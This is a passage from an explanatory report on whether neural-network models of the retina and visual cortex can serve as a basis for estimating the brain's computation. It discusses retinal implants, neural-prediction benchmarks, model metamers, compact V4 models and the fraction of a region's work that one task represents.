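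The response to a missing flash is a good test of the model's resemblance to the retina. Tanaka and colleagues calculated how much each of the 10,368 first-layer units contributed to the burst. A flash that fills the whole image affects every unit in a channel equally, so they could add up the contributions within each channel and compare just eight totals. Three channels, one OFF and two ON, produced most of the effect. The faster ON channel was active only when the flashes came quickly, which moved the burst to the right time.

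That was a plausible mechanism for the retina too. It reproduced the shift in the burst's peak, which an older model with one ON and one OFF pathway had failed to do, and recordings from bipolar cells had already provided evidence against the rival idea of an internal oscillation. But Virgili and Marre report that later work traced the correct timing to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. Earlier experiments had found that the retina can produce a burst without amacrine inhibition, so the amacrine cell seems to matter for when the burst comes. Although the network produced the right output through the wrong mechanism, it can still meet the response standard for ganglion cells. Its internal units can only suggest hypotheses about the retina's mechanism.

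### Natural movies and white noise

White noise tends to average out within a receptive field. If 100 squares each brighten or dim by 10 at random, their average typically changes by only about 1. When a dark object moves into the same receptive field, all 100 squares can dim by 10 together and stay dim. Natural movies therefore push the retina's circuits into states that white noise rarely produces. McIntosh and colleagues found that a network needs a richer set of features to predict responses to natural scenes than to white noise. They also found that their networks, when fitted to one type of stimulus, predicted responses to the other better than LN models did.

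That transfer has limits. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation to natural stimulus statistics*, fitted LN models and convolutional networks to primate ganglion cells. No model trained on either white noise or naturalistic movies accurately predicted responses to the other. The cells' receptive fields also had stronger surrounds during the movies, so the retina seems to change its processing with the stimulus. These results are compatible with the salamander ones, because it is easier for a network to reproduce the timing of a burst than to predict every firing rate under new conditions.

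### Networks for primate retinas

Work on primates began soon after the first salamander network. *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (Batty, Merel and colleagues, 2017) fitted recurrent networks to the responses of parasol cells to natural images. The networks shared features across cells, needed surprisingly little training data and outperformed generalised linear models. Researchers have since fitted convolutional networks to the four most common types of ganglion cell in macaque and human retinas. These networks predicted responses to natural images much better than LN models did.

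The most informative primate experiment compared two networks under changing light. In *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation*, Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024) recorded 57 parasol cells that responded reliably. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on 36 minutes of noise and 8 minutes of naturalistic movies, then tested it on a movie it hadn't been trained on. They built a second network with an extra first layer that simulates how photoreceptors adapt. This layer has 12 adjustable parameters and solves six equations describing the chemistry that turns light into an electrical signal.

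| Test | Ordinary network | With photoreceptor layer |
|---|---|---|
| Primate cells, new movie at the same average light level | 68% | 81% |
| Primate cells, noise 10 times dimmer than any in training | 24% | 54% |
| Rat cells, noise 10,000 times dimmer than in training | −52% | 54% |

The figures are median shares of the explainable variance. A negative score means the network predicted the cell's responses less accurately than a constant guess of its average firing rate. The rat result overstates the second network's ability, because for the dim test Idrees and colleagues gave it settings for rods that they had learned from another rat's retina in dim light. They did not do this in the primate test.

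The first row matters most for everyday vision. A naturalistic movie contains large local changes in brightness even when its average brightness stays constant, so photoreceptors keep adapting as the eye moves. When the researchers replaced the simulated chemistry with a simple linear filter, the score on the movie fell to 73%, which was not reliably better than the ordinary network's.

The added realism also made the network smaller. The best ordinary network had about 874,000 adjustable parameters, and the best one with a photoreceptor layer had about 538,000. Baccus had told Carlsmith that a few nonlinear mechanisms borrowed from biology could probably simplify his networks, though he didn't think it necessary to simulate every ion channel.

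### What the networks leave out

The salamander network takes an image of 2,500 grey pixels, whereas people use roughly 5 million cones in bright light. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because a convolutional network can apply the same filters to a larger image. The filters would need to vary to some extent across the image, since receptive fields in primates are much larger away from the fovea. Modelling colour is also feasible. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* trained a network on recordings from mouse retinas shown a movie in green and ultraviolet, the colours that mice see.

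Slow adaptation is harder to fit into this design because the network receives only the last 0.4 seconds of input, which doesn't show how bright the scene was a minute ago. When McIntosh and colleagues added recurrent connections, their network adapted to contrast without being specifically trained to, but it couldn't handle longer timescales. Baccus said in 2020 that his laboratory had hardly tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim light. The laboratory did have a separate, simplified model of adaptation that worked well across many conditions.

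Most of the networks also predict each cell separately, although neighbouring cells can share random variation. Suppose two cells each fire on half the showings of a picture. They fire together on a quarter of the showings if their noise is independent, and on half if they share all their noise. A model could predict each cell's average response perfectly and still be wrong about how often the cells fire together, which the brain may use. Baccus's laboratory had not yet checked its network for these correlations. He said most people in the field think they are important, although some think matching individual cells is enough.

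The noise within a single cell also matters. Baccus suggested turning predicted firing rates into spikes with a Poisson process, in which the variance of the spike count equals its average. Real ganglion cells often vary less than this, so a replacement retina built that way would be too noisy. McIntosh and colleagues got closer to the real variability by adding noise to the middle layers of their network.

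Nobody can test a model on every possible stimulus. Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes by 2020, and he thought even this might not be enough. The retina also varies between species and between individuals, so a network fitted to salamanders, or even to one person, may need refitting for another species or person. Much of the primate work covers only parasol cells, but Chichilnisky says that different types of ganglion cell do very different things.

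Chichilnisky and Baccus seem to disagree about how close the field is to an adequate model of the retina. Baccus said that full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were in sight, and that networks like his would probably be adequate if scaled up. Chichilnisky said that researchers were "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. Much of the difference arises because Chichilnisky was describing a model that reproduces every spike under every condition, while Baccus was assuming unlimited data about how the cells respond. Both thought an adequate model was possible without simulating each cell's biophysics in detail.

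### Retinal implants as a test of replacement

Chichilnisky also pointed out that researchers don't know when to stop refining a model, because they can't tell which of its errors a person would notice. A working implant would help them find out. If a patient saw normally with a model's spikes in place of the retina's, the remaining errors would matter little for vision.

In 2012, Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath came closest to this test, working in mice. According to their paper *Retinal prosthetic strategy with the capacity to restore normal vision*, implants at the time let people see spots of light and high-contrast edges but not natural images, and most attempts to improve them focused on resolution. Their device also used the retina's code. An encoder converted the image into the spike pattern that a healthy retina would send, and a transducer made the surviving ganglion cells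 fire in that pattern.

HealthDay's *Novel system improves retinal prostheses in mouse model* reports that the device produced firing patterns in blind mice that matched those of normal retinas, and that the mice could follow a moving stimulus with their eyes. The firing patterns are the stronger evidence, since a mouse could track a simple moving pattern using only a small part of the retina's normal output. NewYork-Presbyterian's *An Artificial Retina with the Capacity to Restore Normal Vision* (2012) reports that the researchers said they had also worked out the code of a monkey's retina and hoped to test a device in people quickly.

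Seven years later, Meister told Carlsmith that 30 years of work on artificial retinas had had very little success. In tests, people with implants could not read, and could distinguish letters only if each letter filled their entire visual field. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversation, he blamed the connection to the nerve rather than the computation. Electrodes lying on the retina stimulate many fibres at once. Surgeons can't know in advance which fibre an electrode will reach or what type of ganglion cell that fibre belongs to, and the device can't deliver data to the eye fast enough.

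Such a failure is nearly useless as evidence about a model of the retina, because the electrode can cause it even when the encoder is perfect. Suppose a dark patch appears, and the encoder correctly specifies 20 spikes for an OFF cell and none for the ON cell beside it. If the electrode excites both cells, the brain receives 20 spikes from each.

Patients do seem to have this kind of problem. Carleton and Oesch (2026), in *Inhibitory Circuits Can Restore OFF Pathway Responses in Retinal Prostheses*, note that implants can make blind patients see bright features but not dark ones. They imitated an implant's stimulation in retinas from mice with a degenerative disease and recorded from individual ganglion cells. Most OFF cells responded like ON cells, with one subtype the only exception.

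Chichilnisky warned that large neural networks need complex hardware that uses a lot of power, which is a problem for a device in the eye or on the head. A model that is accurate enough on a laboratory computer may therefore be too demanding for an implant.

Engineers are trying to improve the connection in two main ways. One is optogenetics, which gives surviving cells a protein that makes them respond to light. *Optogenetic therapy* describes the method's advantages as selecting particular cells and controlling them from a distance. Researchers have targeted bipolar cells and dormant cones as well as ganglion cells. The target affects how much of the retina a device replaces. A device that drives bipolar cells leaves the surviving circuits to do much of the retina's computing, so it would replace little more than the photoreceptors even if it restored excellent vision.

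The other approach is to keep the electrodes but choose their signals more carefully. *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation* tested a laboratory prototype on macaque and rat retinas outside the body. The prototype sends a rapid sequence of simple electrical patterns, each chosen to improve the picture that a computer could reconstruct from the resulting spikes. The method relies on later parts of the visual system being slow enough to blend the sequence together. It worked substantially better than converting image brightness directly into current.

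Unlike Nirenberg and Pandarinath's encoder, this prototype selects spikes to preserve the image, whether or not a healthy retina would have sent them in that order. A patient might see well with such signals, particularly if the brain learned to interpret them, although Chichilnisky's approach to implants assumes less of this learning than others do. Good vision would show that the brain can use the prototype's output, but not that the output matched the retina's. To show a match, researchers would also have to compare its spikes with the retina's, as Nirenberg and Pandarinath did for their encoder in mice.

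## Objections to using neural prediction as the criterion

When researchers first scored vision networks on how well they predicted neural responses, the networks that recognised objects best also tended to predict IT best. As networks became more accurate, better recognition no longer tended to come with better predictions of IT.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared the ImageNet accuracy of 104 networks with their scores on three sets of inferotemporal (IT) recordings from Brain-Score. As networks improved on ImageNet in recent years, their predictions of IT became worse. The researchers found the same trade-off when they tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. One network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted these neurons no better than another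 with 74.3%. Training networks without labels, or training them to resist adversarial examples, made no difference.

The second set of recordings also suggested a reason. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but in many different positions, so the recordings showed which parts of a photograph made the neurons fire. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces, but the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks often responded to the background instead.

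Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to name objects while penalising them for relying on different parts of an image than people do. The data on people came from a game in which players marked the important parts of about 200,000 images. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others, though they explained only 50–60% of the variance. The neurons came from areas that respond especially to faces, and ImageNet has no face category, which may have distorted the results. However, the Brain-Score recordings came from neurons selective for objects and showed the same trend.

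Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, which let them change a network's size or training data and keep the rest the same. They fitted two curves to the results:

**neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16**

**behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06**

C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ floating-point operations. The neural score covers recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. A score of 1 is the highest possible on either scale. The curves give these values:

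| Operations used in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

On this curve, the neural score cannot pass 0.48 however much computation goes into training, while the behavioural score keeps rising towards 1. The curves may not hold beyond the range of networks tested.

In this controlled comparison, neural prediction levelled off but didn't get worse, and extra training improved prediction more for IT than for the earlier areas. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found may therefore come from another feature of recent networks, such as their training data, rather than from their accuracy.

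Supporters of the response standard can reply that the divergence between accuracy and neural prediction counts against accuracy as much as against prediction, and that because accuracy has turned out to be a poor substitute, there is good reason to measure neural responses directly. But the divergence leaves an estimator without a network that does well by both standards, so it is not obvious which machine's operations to count.

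### Untrained networks and language models

A network can predict neural activity fairly well before any training. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested dozens of very wide networks with random weights. Some of the convolutional ones predicted brain recordings from monkeys and people almost as accurately as well-known trained networks.

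A network with random weights can predict neural responses because researchers still fit a weighted sum of its units to each neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only when two neighbouring points are both light. No weighted sum of the two points' signals (1 for light, 0 for dark) can reproduce this, but a unit that adds the signals, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero can. A wide layer of random units will probably contain a similar unit by chance, and the fitting step will give it a large weight. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes the related concern that fits with very many adjustable weights can inflate a model's score.

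Training improves neural prediction least in V1. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that training AlexNet on labelled images made it only modestly better at predicting V1 than the same network with random weights. Hand-designed edge filters predicted V1 much better than the trained networks did. In Cadena's V1 experiment, however, a trained network narrowly beat the edge filters, so this comparison depends on the recordings and the models.

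Neural prediction still has some value as a test, even though random networks do well on it. Even before training, a convolutional network works from small patches of the image up to larger ones, roughly as the visual cortex does, and some of its score may reflect this similarity. Gokce and Schrimpf found that fully convolutional networks started with fairly high neural scores, while transformers, whose design assumes less about images, needed far more training to catch up. Training also seems to matter more in later areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on 23 different tasks and found that the choice of task made a big difference to predictions of V4 and a smaller one to predictions of V1.

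Still, a random network can't name an object until someone trains at least a final layer to do so. A moderately good neural score is therefore weak evidence that a machine can do anything useful.

Very different trained systems can also get similar scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, compared nine network designs using brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects, and all nine did well. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, report that language models can predict the visual responses of people and monkeys. Monkeys don't have language, so the match presumably reflects information about a picture's contents that text can also carry, rather than a shared way of processing it.

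### Rankings that change with the measure

Some comparisons don't use fitted weights. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how much the brain's responses to the two pictures in each pair differ, do the same for the network, and check whether the two lists of differences agree. The usual measure of difference is one minus the correlation between the response patterns for the two pictures.

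The result can depend heavily on a small step in preparing the data, such as subtracting each point's average response. Suppose three points in the brain respond to pictures with average strengths of 10, 20 and 30. One picture produces responses of 12, 19 and 29, and another produces 8, 21 and 31. The correlation between these patterns is 0.98, so the two pictures count as almost identical. If researchers first subtract the averages, the patterns become (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1), and the same two pictures count as different as possible, with a correlation of −1.

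A normalisation choice seems to explain one reported success of untrained networks. *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Nils Leutenegger, 2026) used brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images, and found that an untrained network matched human V1 at least as well as a trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026) later traced the untrained network's advantage to an average response pattern left in the data. Removing that pattern reduced its lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

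Leutenegger also tried 28 versions of the analysis on the same scans. Five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset, with eight people, none of the 28 versions favoured the untrained network under the standard normalisation. When Leutenegger left the average pattern in, the untrained network led by 0.116 and was ahead in all eight people. That comparison mostly reflected how strongly each image activated V1 overall, which depended on the image's contrast.

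With fitted weights, the trained network predicted neural responses better than the untrained one in both datasets. But a simple record of local brightness and contrast predicted them better than any network in this comparison, which shows that outperforming an untrained network is a weak test. The trained networks were small and had learned from images 32 pixels wide, so we can't conclude much about the best vision models from this result.

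Researchers have not agreed on which similarity measure to use. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that the choice is still open after a decade because no outside standard defines a good similarity score, so researchers can only compare the measures with one another. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) offers a partial solution by testing how well each measure tells families of networks apart. Stricter measures, which allow less freedom in matching one system to another, did better. But this test assumes that networks from the same family should resemble one another most, which isn't always true.

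### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A model may predict a neuron's responses by detecting something that accompanies what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times for any picture of a plane and 5 times for anything else. An experimenter shows 100 planes, 90 of them against blue sky, and 100 other objects, 10 of them against blue sky. A model that detects only blue sky would correlate at 0.8 with the neuron and predict 64% of its variance. This is better than most networks do on real neurons in V4 or IT, but the model would miss every plane in a hangar.

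According to *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), Bowers and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that networks can get high similarity scores while using different features from the brain. They also questioned the assumption that evolution or learning optimised biological vision for classifying objects. Simple features may add to the problem with similarity scores, because they can have a disproportionately large effect compared with complex ones.

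Researchers can break these accidental links by designing the pictures carefully. Yamins and colleagues placed their objects on unrelated backgrounds, which rules out the blue-sky explanation for their IT results. Closed-loop experiments like the one in V4 are a stronger check.

However, it isn't always clear which features are accidental. Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT disproportionately well because of how they process backgrounds. Feather, Khosla and colleagues reply that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should include some background processing. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that IT represents only an object's category. But it doesn't explain the maps by Linsley and colleagues, in which accurate networks responded to the background while the neurons responded mainly to faces and objects. Researchers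 have to judge for each neuron whether a network's use of the background is a flaw.

### Images that only the network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied which differences between images barely affect a network's activity. They recorded the activity that a natural picture produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of random noise until it produced almost the same activity. They call the resulting image a model metamer.

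Many different images, called metamers, can produce the same activity in a network because each stage discards information. For example, a unit that adds two pixels outputs 8 for both (3, 5) and (8, 0), and no later stage that receives only this sum can tell them apart. If a network discards the same information as human vision, people should still recognise the object in its metamers.

People could recognise metamers from the early stages of standard networks, but their performance fell to near chance (about 6%, with 16 categories to choose from) for metamers from the last stages, which often looked like noise. The networks still recognised these metamers as easily as the original pictures. Five of the networks tested had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a neural prediction benchmark at the time, so a high rank did not prevent this mismatch with human recognition.

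Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture failed in much the same way. Training against adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still found them harder to recognise than natural pictures. Some changes that helped people recognise the metamers did not improve the networks' neural predictions. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that each network had learned to ignore things that neither the task nor human vision requires ignoring.

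Unrecognisable metamers almost never occur in nature, so a machine could have them and still work well on everyday scenes. That is a good defence if the machine only has to recognise objects, but a much weaker one if neural prediction is supposed to show that the machine can replace a region without anyone listing the region's jobs. A network that can't distinguish a photograph from an image that looks like noise to people has lost information that their visual systems retain, and the region may use that information for one of its unlisted jobs.

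### Activity that may not belong to the task

A model that perfectly matched a region's activity could also be reproducing activity unrelated to the region's task. Researchers exclude random variation when they calculate the noise ceiling, but activity that is predictable and irrelevant is harder to exclude. The mouse model by Wang and colleagues receives the animal's running speed and pupil size as well as the video, so part of its score may come from predicting movement signals that contribute nothing to vision.

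Some activity might also only maintain neurons and their connections. If this activity occurred independently of the pictures, it would count as noise. But if certain pictures reliably triggered it, a model would need to reproduce it to get a perfect score, and an estimator would count the computation for maintenance as part of seeing. The replacement standard has the same problem only if the maintenance affects the region's output.

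This problem raises the estimate, whereas the metamers suggest that the networks leave something out. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The extra computation may be small for simple signals. Running speed, for example, is a single number at each moment, so a model can add its effect on a neuron with one more weight.

### Comparing the model with a second brain

Feather, Khosla and colleagues recommend judging a model against the differences between animals, which addresses some of these problems. Their NeuroAI Turing Test requires a model to be as close to a brain as two brains are to each other. Researchers choose a measure and use it to compare each animal with every other animal, and the model with each animal. The model meets this requirement if a statistical test can't distinguish the two sets of scores and the model's scores aren't systematically worse. A model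 of a whole animal must also behave like one, differing no more than individuals differ from each other.

Comparing a network's similarity score with a second monkey's provides a reference point for judging it. Suppose a loose measure gives the network 0.80 and the monkey 0.82, while a strict measure gives them 0.40 and 0.75. The loose measure barely separates the two, but the strict one reveals a large gap. Feather and her co-authors accept that each measure produces its own version of the test, and they recommend using the strictest kind of matching that suits the scientific question.

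The standard is also not too strict. A second monkey can see, so a test that its visual cortex would fail is too strict to define "the same task". Networks have reached nearly 90% of the level set by other animals in mouse visual cortex. They come close to that level in the rodent entorhinal cortex, a region linked to navigation, but still fall clearly short of it in human hearing.

Two systems can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose another monkey's neurons and a network each predict 60% of the explainable variance in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. The second monkey's neurons may miss only harmless differences between individuals, while the network may miss something that every monkey needs in order to see. The test can reveal this only if researchers choose pictures or behaviour that depend on the missing part. Feather, Khosla and colleagues say that controlled experiments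 fit within their framework, so researchers could use metamers or redesigned pictures for this purpose.

The statistical part also needs more animals than most recordings include. Many of the monkey experiments described so far used two, which gives one brain-to-brain score and two scores for the network. Even if both network scores are worse, that order would occur by chance one time in three, so the difference could never be significant in a rank-based test. The result would then depend entirely on a comparison of averages.

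Someone estimating how much computation is enough to do what a person does may also find the behavioural requirement too strict. Feather, Khosla and colleagues note that researchers don't generally consider a model brain-like if it performs far better than people, but for this purpose better performance is no reason to reject a machine.

### Much smaller models of V4

Passing any of these tests would not show that a model is the right size. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) tried to find how small a network could be while still predicting neurons in V4. *Nature* published a version in February 2026, according to Samuel Diamond of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

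The researchers recorded from V4 in three macaques over 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in each. They first built a large model that passed each image through part of ResNet50, an object-recognition network, and then through a group of smaller networks trained on the recordings. Averaging the group's predictions reduced the effect of each network's errors.

They then compressed the large model in two steps:

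1. They had the large model predict responses to 12 million images and trained a five-layer network to copy those predictions.
2. They removed filters that contributed little and retrained the network, stopping when its performance had dropped by 5% relative to the large model's.

They did this separately for each neuron. The final networks had about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large model and about 500 times fewer than the version based on ResNet50 alone.

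| Model | Median explainable variance predicted in V4 |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 features with a weighted sum | 45% |
| Large model trained on V4 recordings | 60% |
| Compact model, one per neuron | 55% |

The compact models therefore lost five percentage points through compression and still beat ResNet50 by ten. The large model has about 60 million parameters, so a 5,000-fold reduction leaves roughly 12,000. A typical compact model has 164 filters, few enough to show in one diagram.

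The researchers still needed the large model to find the small ones. When they trained the small network directly on the recordings, it predicted only 11% of the explainable variance, because there were too few real responses to learn from. So a network can need far more parameters to learn a neuron's pattern of responses than to reproduce it.

Cowley and colleagues also checked that the compact models hadn't merely kept accidental regularities from the large one. They used the models to choose natural images that should strongly excite particular neurons, and these images produced about 2.4 times the average response. Images they designed from scratch produced about 2.5 times the average, although the models had predicted these would work much better than the natural ones. In another test, they changed a picture's pixels by an average of only 4% of the full brightness range, which people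 could barely see. These changes could strongly raise or lower a neuron's response, in the direction the model predicted.

Smaller models have worked elsewhere too. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* introduces simplified networks for V1, and *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* found that compressed networks predicted human brain scans better than the original network in parts of several visual areas. An estimator who counts a standard network's operations because the network predicts the cortex well may therefore include a lot of unnecessary computation.

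The factor of 5,000 applies to models of single neurons, and V4 contains a great many neurons, so it is harder to work out how far a model of the whole region could be compressed. A model of many neurons could use the same early stages for all of them, because the compact models' early filters were similar from neuron to neuron and most of the specialisation came later, when each model combined those filters' outputs. But it would also have to account for the 45% of the explainable variance that the compact models miss, and the experiment doesn't show whether that part would be equally easy to compress.

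## What fraction of a region's work one task represents

An estimator has to divide a classifier's operation count by the coverage fraction to get an operation count for the visual cortex. The coverage fraction is the share of the region's processing capacity that the classifier's task represents. Nobody has measured this fraction, and it isn't clear that a well-defined one exists.

In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a variant of an analogy that Nick Beckstead suggested. Carlsmith worries that the question may have no true answer, so he isn't sure it makes sense to say even that the fraction is at least a millionth.

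A wheelbarrow and a horse can both move a load of bricks. But the wheelbarrow needs a person to push and balance it, and the horse uses the same legs to gallop, jump and kick, so no part of its legs is specifically for moving bricks. To work out what fraction of the legs' muscle the task needs, one has to ask a more definite question, such as how much leg muscle an animal would need if it only ever carried 50 kilograms over flat ground. That amount would be hard to work out, but dividing it by the horse's actual leg muscle would give a fraction. Several such questions can be asked about the visual cortex, and they have very different answers.

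### Counting neurons or activity

The simplest measure is the share of the region's neurons that perform the task, which would work if one patch of cortex classified objects and did nothing else. Nobody has found such a patch, and without one, Carlsmith sees no obvious way to express the fraction as a volume or a number of neurons.

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* avoided estimating the fraction by assuming that an image classifier does everything V1 does, which sets the fraction to one. The author chose V1 alone to leave out anything that current algorithms definitely don't cover. The author withdrew the assumption after collecting most of the data, on realising that the visual cortex also pieces together glimpses from successive eye movements and works out what is moving. The article also shows that V1's share of the brain depends on the measure used,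 at about 1% by volume but only 0.3% by number of neurons.

An estimator can count activity instead. Carlsmith suggests that the share of spikes or signalling energy that a task accounts for might be a loose guide. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler likewise uses the share of the brain's current activity that a task would need. He counts what he calls immediate neural activity, which includes any activity the brain could currently apply to tasks but excludes the formation of long-term memories.

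A task's share of a region's activity can differ greatly from its share of the region's neurons. Drexler compares the brain to a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many specialist modules but runs only a few for each input. If such a network has 100 equal modules and uses one at a time, the active module holds 1% of the weights but does all of the current work. Such designs have increased networks' capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. Drexler bases his fractions on cortical volume. He considers this cautious because the areas a task needs are probably more active than average while the brain performs it.

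Recording a region's activity wouldn't show what fraction of it serves one task, because the same spike can serve several. When someone glances at a cup, a V1 neuron that responds to its rim fires once, and later areas can use that spike both to recognise the cup and to judge how far away it is. Subtracting the activity of a person who only looks at pictures from that of a person who names them could give a result close to zero, because the visual cortex seems to recognise objects whether or not the task requires it. In the recordings by Kar et al., IT showed the same delay on hard pictures in monkeys that were only looking.

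The amount of activity also depends on how well neurons suit the task. Carlsmith doubts that the neural resources people use to play noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go would correspond to the FLOP/s that machines have needed to match human players. He considers object recognition a better test of the brain's potential, because animals have always needed to identify predators and food.

Drexler accepts that his fraction is ambiguous but thinks it always has plausible bounds. He puts the visual cortex at about 20% of the brain and argues that it uses substantial resources to extract features much as a convolutional network does. He concludes that it would be hard to argue that this work takes less than a thousandth or more than a tenth of the brain's activity, which is equivalent to between 0.5% and 50% of the visual cortex's activity.

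He needs only loose bounds like these to find out whether a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s computer exceeds the brain's capacity. A classifier running ten times a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or one hundred-thousandth of that computer's capacity. His conclusion holds if the equivalent neural task takes more than one hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity, and his lower bound is a hundred times higher than that. The wheelbarrow question challenges this argument because the wide margin helps only if the task takes up a definite fraction of the brain's activity.

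### Where the figure of 7% comes from

Carlsmith made one attempt to derive a coverage fraction from data. The calculation, in an endnote to the Open Philanthropy edition of his report, uses the V1 recordings by Cadena and colleagues and has three parts:

- About half of the recorded neurons responded reliably enough to the pictures to stay in the analysis.
- In those neurons, the pictures accounted for about 28% of the variance in firing.
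- Networks trained to recognise objects could predict about 50% of that 28%.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07, so the networks explain about 7% of the variance in V1's activity. Carlsmith treats this as a minimum because he assumes the pictures explain nothing in the excluded half.

The figure is probably a little low even if its assumptions hold, because the excluded half includes neurons that the researchers couldn't test. Of the neurons they could test, 63% passed, and using that share instead of half raises the figure to about 9%.

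Carlsmith adapted the method from Olshausen and Field, who in 2005 multiplied the share of V1 neurons that researchers had characterised (about 40%) by the share of those neurons' variance that models could explain (30–40%). They concluded that neuroscience could account for 12–16% of "V1 function". The step from variance to function is weak, because variance measures how much a neuron's firing changes, not how much computation it takes to produce the change.

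Suppose a neuron fires ten extra spikes when a picture is bright and one extra spike when it contains a face. Half of the pictures are bright, and half contain a face, independently of brightness. Brightness then accounts for 10² ÷ (10² + 1²), or 99% of the variance. A machine can measure brightness by averaging the pixels, but it needs a deep network to find faces. A model that predicts 99% of this neuron's variance could therefore leave out almost all of the computation.

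A similar problem arises with the V1 recordings. The bank of edge filters that Cadena and colleagues tested predicted 45.6% of the explainable variance, so by Carlsmith's method it covers about 6% of V1. That is nearly the same share as for a network that can name objects, which the filter bank can't do.

The length of time over which spikes are counted also affects the result. Suppose a neuron fires an average of three spikes in the 60 milliseconds that the researchers counted for each picture, with a noise variance of 3, as in a Poisson process. If differences between the pictures add a variance of 1.2, they account for 1.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 29% of the total variance. Counting the same steady response for ten times as long multiplies the noise variance by 10 and the picture variance by 100, so the pictures' share rises to 120 ÷ 150, or 80%. The coverage figure would rise from 7% to 20% even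 though the neuron's response hadn't changed.

The variance that pictures don't explain may be noise rather than a sign that V1 is performing another task. *High precision coding in visual cortex* reports that weighted combinations of about 20,000 simultaneously recorded neurons were much less noisy than single neurons. Later areas might combine V1's signals in a similar way and lose little information to noise.

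The coverage figure also rises as models improve. Du, in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, reports that small networks fitted to V1 recordings explain about 70% of the variance. Using 70% instead of 50% would raise it to about 10%, although the neurons would be doing the same work. The figure would also no longer measure how much of V1 a classifier covers, because these networks learned from the neurons' responses rather than from naming objects.

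### Work that several tasks share

Suppose a region's processing costs 100 units. It spends 60 on a front end that extracts features from the image, then 5 on classifying objects, 10 on judging depth and 25 on tracking motion. All three of these tasks use the front end. Classification's share depends on the question:

| Question | Cost in units | Share of the region |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the region save if it stopped classifying? | 5 | 5% |
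| How much does classifying cost if the three tasks split the front end equally? | 5 + 20 = 25 | 25% |
| How much would it cost to classify and do nothing else? | 5 + 60 = 65 | 65% |

The right share of the region's work for an ordinary image classifier is 65%. The classifier starts from pixels, so its operation count includes extracting features, and the region's share should include that too.

Suppose a machine needs 10⁸ FLOP/s to do one unit of work. A classifier then needs 6.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and a machine that does everything the region does needs 10¹⁰. Dividing the classifier's figure by 0.65 gives the correct 10¹⁰. Dividing it by 0.25 gives 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 1.3 × 10¹¹, which is 13 times too high.

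The 5% share is right if an estimator counts only the operations that a classification module adds to a network that already extracts the features, as DINOv3 does. In the example, the module adds 5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.05 again gives 10¹⁰. The equal split is a fair way to allocate operations, but it doesn't correspond to any machine someone might build.

Stand-alone shares can't be added. Depth alone would take 70 units and motion alone 85, so the three shares come to 220%. An estimator with one network for classification and another for depth can't claim that together they cover 135% of the region's work. A single network that did both jobs would take 75 units, so the two jobs cover 75%.

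This kind of sharing works well in artificial networks. Carlsmith cites a hearing experiment in which researchers searched for the best network design for recognising both speech and music. The best design processed all sounds together in its early stages, then split into two pathways. It did both tasks as well as people. Its middle layers best predicted activity in the early parts of the auditory cortex, and its later layers best predicted activity in the later parts. This makes shared early processing plausible in the brain, but it doesn't show how much of the computation is shared.

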